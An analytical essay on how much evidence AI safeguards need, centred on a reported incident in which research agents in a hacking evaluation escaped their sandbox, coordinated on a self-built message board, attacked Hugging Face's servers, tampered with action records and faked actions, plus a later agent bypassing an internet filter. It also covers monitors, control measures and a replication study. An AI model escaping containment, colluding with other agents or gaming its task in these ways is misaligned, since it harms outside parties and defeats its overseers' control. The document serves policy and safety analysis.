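OpenAI's most precise claim is that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the break-in. The company had previously focused this kind of monitoring on internal coding agents rather than on research runs.

The transcripts partly support the claim. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked actions. But the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, possibly because they thought the scoring program wouldn't read it. A monitor would therefore have had plenty of evidence to find and time to find it, since agents were on the internet three days before they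 first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

Still, OpenAI expanded the monitor after it knew what had happened, so the monitor's success on the July records is unsurprising, as is the success of Uber's revised software in a replay of the Tempe crash. OpenAI also does not report a false-alarm rate. If the monitor often interrupts harmless research, staff may learn to ignore it.

An alarm can also prevent a failure only if somebody acts on it. Staff let the run continue after the alarm of 27 June, but began stopping the tests within six hours of one on 19 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The monitor and this rule together would probably have prevented the attack, but the evidence for the monitor alone supports only the claim that it would have given an earlier warning.

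Hugging Face probably limited the damage by cutting off the agents' access, although the attack was already fading. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes Hugging Face as having caught and contained the attack. Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that the agents lost access on 13 July, when Hugging Face says it cut them off. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. But agents were still copying source code on 13 July, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July.

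### Safeguards that OpenAI left out of the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop its customers from using its models for dangerous hacking. Based on its tests of these filters, OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that the filters would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though they did not assess this. Both are probably right, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would also have blocked the test. OpenAI therefore has to decide what should replace the filters while it measures what a model can do without them.

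The instructions and software that surround a model in OpenAI's products are easier to keep in place during a test. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task, both with this product set-up and with the simpler one it uses for research models. In preliminary experiments, the product set-up could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

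This is the best evidence for any of the missing safeguards because it comes from experiments. But "could fall" may describe the best result rather than the average. By late July, OpenAI had also locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so the experiments may not have included it.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If the reduction had applied equally to joining the attack, about 7 agents would have joined instead of 700, and one agent can be enough to break in. But agents drew each other in through the message board, so the attack might never have started with so few. The experiment measured single agents, so it can't show which would have happened.

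OpenAI also tested a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. In each recorded run that OpenAI checked, the reviewer would have flagged most but not all of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on a task, so an agent whose action was refused might have found another that the reviewer allowed.

### Impossible tasks

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness the agent must use doesn't allow the attack it has to carry out. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the 700 solved tasks.

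OpenAI could make this comparison because it knew the base rate. The transcripts support the same conclusion, since Wijk and colleagues found that it was usually agents with impossible tasks that looked for a way to cheat. Leaving out these tasks would very probably have reduced the number of agents on the board.

It is less clear whether this would have prevented the attack. Some unsolved tasks may be possible but very hard, and agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked, so hard tasks could have had a similar effect. It is also not always easy to tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

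The agents were also instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The agents in the transcripts discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. The rule was therefore not sufficient, but it may have restrained some of the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board.

### The message board, rebuilt

Wang and colleagues recreated the step at which agents start using a channel nobody had assigned them. They gave 70 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, separate sandboxes on an offline network. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent by mistake. One line in the settings listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it.

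All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 of them posted a request, the first after 62 seconds. In the matched control, where the same line listed a read-only copy, none of the 70 agents posted.

The 70 appear to include agents that had their keys and no reason to ask, so it is fairer to compare 11 of 70 with 0 of 70. If the agents had acted independently, chance would produce such a large difference only about 3 times in 10,000. They weren't fully independent, because each could read the others' posts and one request may have prompted the next. Even so, the listing is by far the best explanation for the posts.

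In the control, the board was still running, but the settings didn't mention it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of mentioning a board rather than the effect of removing one. Removing the board would prevent posts on it, but agents might create another. In July, OpenAI's agents had no listed board, so they made one out of a service for installing software, and they made another after OpenAI's repairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also weaker than the models in the attack, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent. The zero is therefore weak evidence that such a model would give up if it found no board.

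In a further run, Wang and colleagues added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted, so such a rule is not sufficient. That 78% is well above the 31% who posted without the rule, but this run was also larger and included an extra sentence about scoring, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rule backfired or whether it discouraged any agents. A company choosing between the two safeguards has better reason to remove the channel than to forbid its use.

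The replication leaves out what made the board dangerous in July. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent received help or joined a common project. Wang and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the escape from the sandbox, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

The July records are better evidence about the effect of cooperation. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But a single agent found a set of exposed Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way to extract data from the company's servers. That agent might have found them without the board, but it might also never have looked, because the interest in Hugging Face grew out of the agents' joint work. Removing the board would almost certainly have made the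 attack smaller, but it is much less certain that this would have prevented it.

### The incident of 20 September

By 25 July, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym, removed the shared service from its research sandboxes and shut down the research model. Its August report describes further measures, some of them unfinished.

| Stage on 26 August | Measures |
|---|---|
| Described as in force | A ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, apart from a controlled cache; monitoring of reasoning in the training and evaluation of frontier models |
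| Under way | Tighter internet restrictions across all research systems; monitoring of every run in which a model can use tools |
| In development | Automatic shutdown of evaluations when nobody answers an alarm; tools to halt a whole class of evaluations; fixed triggers for escalating an incident |

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run.

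What this incident shows about the measures depends on which of them covered the run. If OpenAI had classed the run as high-risk, the ban on internet access was in force and failed, so such a ban is not sufficient to keep agents off the internet. If the run was in a lower class, the unfinished restrictions may not have covered it yet, and the incident shows a gap in coverage. Either way, the incident doesn't refute the narrower claim that the measures prevent attacks like the one in July, because querying a chatbot is not an attack on another company.

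OpenAI's response suggests that it did not consider the measures sufficient. By 25 September, it had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), reports that the company will resume only when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. But the article links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites, rather than to the escape of 20 September.

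That difference affects what the pause can show. An incident counts against the August measures only if it happened after they took effect, regardless of when it became public. The same applies to another case that became public in September. Wang and colleagues note that the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent's access to government health portals that month. To show whether the measures have made escapes rarer, OpenAI would need to give the date of each incident, the controls that applied to the run, and the number of similar runs before and after August in which nothing went wrong.

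## How strong must the evidence be before a safeguard is required?

OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack without knowing which changes would have prevented it. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October 2026, describes the company's more drastic step of moving the training and evaluation of its most advanced models offline. Nobody had shown that this was necessary to prevent another attack, and OpenAI didn't have to show it before acting.

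A safeguard's cost and the harm a failure would do affect whether to act on a claim about the safeguard, but not whether the claim is true. A company can reasonably install a cheap safeguard that probably won't prevent a serious failure, or reject an expensive one that would almost certainly prevent a minor failure.

### Cost, loss and probability

Suppose a deployment fails with probability f₀ without a safeguard and f₁ with it. A failure causes a loss L, and the safeguard costs C. The expected cost is f₀L without the safeguard and f₁L + C with it, so the safeguard is worth requiring when

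(f₀ − f₁)L > C.

In other words, the reduction in the probability of failure, multiplied by the loss, must exceed the cost.

Usually nobody knows the reduction. If p is the probability that the safeguard works at all, and a working safeguard lowers the probability of failure by Δ, the expected reduction is pΔ. The rule then becomes

p > C/(ΔL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the minimum confidence in the safeguard that justifies its cost. This probability is low when the safeguard costs little and the potential loss is large, so weak evidence can be enough.

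Suppose that each deployment in the invented data lasted a year and that an unwanted deletion costs $200,000. If the confirmation step accounts for the whole difference between the two groups, it lowers the probability of failure by 17.5 percentage points, which is worth $35,000 per deployment. But the companies chose whether to have the step, so a sceptic might see only a 20% chance that it works, and an 80% chance that the companies with the step had fewer failures because they were more careful. The table compares the step with paying an observer to watch the agent, assuming that the observer would prevent just as many failures if the idea worked.

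| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Expected benefit if 20% likely to work | Expected benefit if 90% likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | $2,000 | 5.7% | $7,000 | $31,500 |
| Paid observer | $30,000 | 86% | $7,000 | $31,500 |

The sceptic should accept the confirmation step and reject the observer. Someone who is 90% confident in the observer could justify adding it, but probably not if a working confirmation step is already in place, because that would leave little for the observer to prevent.

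The estimate should include the chance that a safeguard backfires. If there is also a 5% chance that the prompts lead employees to stop watching the agent, and that the failure rate rises by 10 percentage points as a result, the sceptic's expected benefit falls from $7,000 to $6,000.

A company that doesn't bear the whole loss may turn down a safeguard that passes this test. If customers bear $150,000 of the $200,000, the company's expected benefit by the sceptic's estimate is only $1,750, which is less than the cost of the step. A regulator could therefore have good reason to require a safeguard that few companies would choose.

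Competition also affects whether a safeguard is worth its burden. Steven Adler, a former researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit justified the burden for one company acting alone. OpenAI has since tried to keep training workable by giving its models a large stored collection of web pages in place of the live internet. A rule for all developers would remove another part of the burden, because no developer would fall behind a rival by obeying it.

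Developers sometimes publish the cost of a safeguard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million a year on running agents would spend another $2 million a year on monitoring. If a serious incident would cost $100 million, the monitoring would have to lower the yearly probability of one by more than 2 percentage points to justify its cost.

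For the largest risks, the inputs may be little more than guesses. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. The objection has force. A $1 million safeguard against a $1 trillion failure breaks even if it lowers the probability of that failure by one in a million, and no study could distinguish so small a reduction from no effect or a slight increase. But someone still has to decide whether to require the safeguard, and leaving it out also relies on a guess about the probability.

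### Adding a safeguard and dropping one

A safeguard can pass the rule without being necessary. The confirmation step passes even though 48 invented deployments did well without it, and it could still pass if another safeguard worked equally well. Campaigners who call a safeguard "necessary" when they mean that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks are making a claim that a single counterexample can refute.

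Necessity matters more when someone proposes to drop or replace a safeguard, because the decision depends on how often failures would occur with whatever safeguards are left in place. Suppose that only permanent data loss is costly, and that a company with a confirmation step has added a window in which staff can undo deletions. If 1% of deployments lose data with the window alone and 0.5% with both safeguards, the confirmation step is worth only $1,000 a year, and the company can save money by dropping it. But if the window doesn't cover one of the places where the agent can delete data, the step may still be necessary there.

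The company needs to know what happens when the undo window is the only safeguard, perhaps from a simulation or from deployments that never had the step. The comparison that justified adding the step doesn't show this, because it didn't measure the step's effect alongside an undo window. A record without incidents while both safeguards were in place doesn't show it either, because of the preparedness paradox again: the step may be what prevented the incidents.

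Keeping a safeguard can also cost less than introducing it. If $1,500 of the $2,000 went on installation, keeping the confirmation step costs $500 a year, and the break-even probability falls from 5.7% to 1.4%. Someone who thinks the step has a 3% chance of working should keep it if it is already installed, but should not install it otherwise.

A safeguard can also be a promise, which a company can withdraw. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Such a promise can prevent harm only in the situation that triggers it, so years without harm before then are not evidence that it was unnecessary. To judge the rollback, we would have to estimate what a pause by one company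 would achieve while its rivals continued training.

### Parachutes

Doctors have long argued about how much proof an obvious precaution needs. In 2003, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock review of randomised trials of parachutes in the *British Medical Journal*. They found no trials, and argued that common sense can sometimes justify a precaution without one.

Almost everyone who falls from a high-flying aircraft without a parachute dies, almost everyone with a working one lives, and we know the physical reason. No plausible confounder could produce a difference that large. A few people have survived such falls without a parachute, so it isn't strictly necessary, but nobody treats that as a reason to jump without one.

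In 2018, Robert Yeh and colleagues randomly gave 23 volunteers either a parachute or an empty backpack and had them jump from aircraft parked on the ground. The average jump was about 0.6 metres, and no volunteer died or suffered a major injury. People would join such a trial only if the danger was trivial, so its result didn't apply to jumps from aircraft in flight. A company's test of AI agents could have the same flaw if the company agreed to remove the confirmation step only where the agents couldn't do much damage. The company would probably find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that agents with access to live data don't need the step either.

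Others have objected that few treatments resemble parachutes. Also in 2018, Michael Hayes and colleagues collected medical practices that other authors had likened to parachutes. Researchers had tested most of these practices in randomised trials, and only a minority of those tested had shown a clear benefit, so doctors had been too quick to think the benefit obvious.

Some AI safeguards are almost as obviously effective as parachutes. We don't need a trial to know that an agent with no access to a database can't delete it. The benefit of a confirmation step is less obvious, because most of the invented deployments without one were fine, and it works only if a busy employee reads the prompt. Anyone who thinks a safeguard is too obvious to test should be able to show that it changes outcomes nearly as much as a parachute does for someone falling.

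Most evidence in medicine is less clear-cut. Many health organisations rate it with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low, and reviewers then adjust the rating.

| Reasons to lower the rating | Reasons to raise it |
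|---|---|
| Flaws in how researchers did the studies | A large effect |
| Results that disagree with one another | A larger dose goes with a larger effect |
| Evidence about different people, treatments or outcomes | Likely confounders would have hidden the effect, not created it |
| Too few cases for a precise estimate | |
| Signs that some results went unpublished | |

An observational study that finds a fivefold difference in risk can have its evidence rating raised by two levels. Reviewers would be unwise to raise the rating for the invented data, even though unprotected deployments failed eight times as often as protected ones. The companies that installed the safeguard may have been more careful anyway, and the failure rate for protected deployments is based on a single failure. The evidence would stay at low or fall to very low. Evidence from the rebuilt Replit incident would start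 with a higher rating because the experimenters controlled the hazard, but its rating would fall as evidence about the original event because the models and circumstances differed.

GRADE also separates certainty about an effect from the strength of a recommendation. A panel considers the treatment's possible benefits and harms, what patients value and what the treatment costs. It can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for example when the patient may otherwise die and the treatment might help. AI policy has no established body that makes such recommendations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and cites GRADE's framework for moving from evidence to decisions.

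### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before pursuing "highly committal" AI policy to address it. Casper and colleagues replied that such a standard can lead governments to neglect serious risks, because the available evidence is biased.

They give several reasons to expect bias. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and some have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine clean flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, so they were weak evidence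 that the shuttle was safe.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They criticise the 2024 article because five of its authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, some of which AI regulation might affect. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it, for instance by requiring documentation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including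 registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring reports, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors took a similar view in 2025. They acknowledged that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor AI systems in use, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also favoured deciding in advance how to respond if certain evidence appears, so that people who expect different evidence can still agree on a policy.

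Both groups want policy to rest on evidence, think governments should help produce it, and support disclosure, evaluation and monitoring now. They differ mainly in emphasis when a restriction is burdensome and the evidence is still weak. Bommasani and his co-authors worry more about adopting measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues worry more about the harm done while waiting for stronger evidence.

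The decision rule partly supports each side. A highly committal policy usually has a high cost, which raises the break-even probability, as Bommasani's group would expect. But a larger potential loss lowers it, so it would be a mistake to require strong evidence for every costly measure. Process rules tend to cost little, which favours Casper and colleagues' position, although they admit that some of the measures they propose, such as risk assessments, could be burdensome.

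Waiting can also be expensive. If a regulator delays the $2,000 confirmation step for a year while researchers study it, the sceptic's figures imply an expected loss of $5,000 per deployment, or $5 million across 1,000 deployments. The sceptic should wait before requiring the $30,000 observer, but also pay for research on it. The research has a 20% chance of showing that the observer works, in which case using it would save a net $5,000 per deployment each year. Across 1,000 deployments, a study that settled the question would be worth up to $1 million for each year in which companies could use the result.

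It is less clear whether a rule requiring a particular safeguard concerns substance or process. Requiring human confirmation restricts what an agent can do alone, but it could also be seen as a rule about how a company operates. Requiring companies to record whether they use confirmation is clearly a process rule. The regular monitoring reports that Casper and colleagues propose could supply the base rate, which incident reports can't.

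### Who has to provide the evidence

When evidence is scarce, whether a safeguard is required can depend on who has to provide the evidence. In several safety-critical industries, the organisation that wants to operate the system has to provide it, by presenting a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to advanced AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

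OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model enters each new stage, including deployment.

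In a safety case, the developer argues that its safeguards are together sufficient to keep the risk acceptably low, but doesn't have to show that any one of them is necessary. A failure that happens despite the safeguards counts against this claim, so the most useful tests are serious attempts to cause one. OpenAI set its strongest models to attack its new training environment, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI was then able to repair these weaknesses. But the escape of 20 September, which came after OpenAI had tightened its research systems in response to the Hugging Face attack, is a reason not to assume that all the weaknesses are gone.

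The standard for "acceptably safe" matters as much as the tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the safeguards on its Astra model "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that framework, gathered the evidence and judged whether the safeguards met the standard.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes the internal checks in OpenAI's training guidelines. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause all the affected runs at once. These rules are sensible because they make it easier to stop a run than to continue it. But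 the reviewers still work for the company that wants the model, so outside auditors would need enough access to challenge their conclusion.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes shared safety standards that would extend the same burden to other developers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as one reason for common standards.

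### Negligence

In an ordinary negligence case, the person who suffered the harm must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the harm would not have happened without that failure. English and American courts generally require each point to be more likely than not, so the probability of necessity must exceed 50%.

An English case from 1969, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, shows that one of the two requirements can be met without the other. A night watchman went to hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine him and sent word that he should go home, and the man died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent but rejected the widow's claim, because doctors could not have given the antidote in time and the man would probably have died even with proper treatment.

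Some American courts decide whether a precaution was reasonable by using a test that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is close to the decision rule above. The but-for test is separate and concerns a single event.

Some safeguards pass the decision rule even though a claimant could rarely prove that leaving them out caused a particular loss. The weaker safeguard from earlier lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%, so its probability of necessity is 25% if it never causes a failure. At $200,000 per failure, it saves an average of $10,000 per deployment, so a company should install it if it costs $2,000. But without further evidence from the case, such as logs, a court should find that the safeguard probably wouldn't have prevented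 the failure. Companies that leave it out might then never have to pay, which is one argument for requiring it by law instead of relying on lawsuits. A court may relax the but-for test and use something like the NESS test when two causes were each enough for the harm.

A developer's own statements may help a claimant. OpenAI says that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If someone sued over the attack, this statement would be useful evidence of causation, though it wouldn't show that OpenAI was careless to leave those safeguards out of a test of hacking ability. But Casper and colleagues warn that liability gives companies a reason to avoid writing down dangers, and cite legal advice to that effect. They would therefore require developers to document dangers and let courts compare the documentation with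 what other developers produced.

### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a weaker causal link for reporting an incident than a court would for awarding damages. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one.

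That link is between the AI system and the harm, so the provider doesn't have to show that a missing safeguard caused the incident or that adding one would have prevented it. The low standard makes sense because a report is much less of a burden than a ban or a redesign, and because the deadlines are short: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. By comparison, OpenAI took about six weeks to publish its technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

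The definition mostly leaves out near misses, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm follows.

Even a weak causal test can be hard to apply when several systems are involved. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. The phrase "indirectly leads to" might cover each of those algorithms, but a provider that looks only at its own system may see nothing to report.

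### Matching the evidence to the claim

The following table is a synthesis, not an official standard. It lists the minimum evidence needed to give each kind of claim real support, though that evidence may fall well short of proof.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Failure always happens without the safeguard | Several unprotected cases, chosen without regard to outcome, that all failed; one reliable record of a survivor refutes the claim |
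| Failure never happens with the safeguard | A run of protected cases that faced the hazard without failing; this only limits the failure rate, and one protected failure refutes the claim |
| The safeguard makes failure less likely | Failure rates with and without it, in groups that were otherwise similar or that researchers assigned at random |
| The safeguard would have prevented this failure | Evidence of its effect in similar cases, plus records showing that it would have applied to this one |
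| The safeguard prevented a failure here | A record of what it stopped, plus evidence that neither a later barrier nor luck would have stopped it |
| At least one of several safeguards is needed | Failures with none of them, plus successes with different ones in otherwise similar cases |
| The safeguard can go, or another can replace it | The failure rate with only the remaining or new safeguards, under the same hazard |
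| The system is safe enough to run | A stated limit on risk, test results that fit within it, and determined attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| The safeguard should be compulsory | A defensible estimate that the expected reduction in loss exceeds the cost; strong evidence only if the cost is high relative to the loss |
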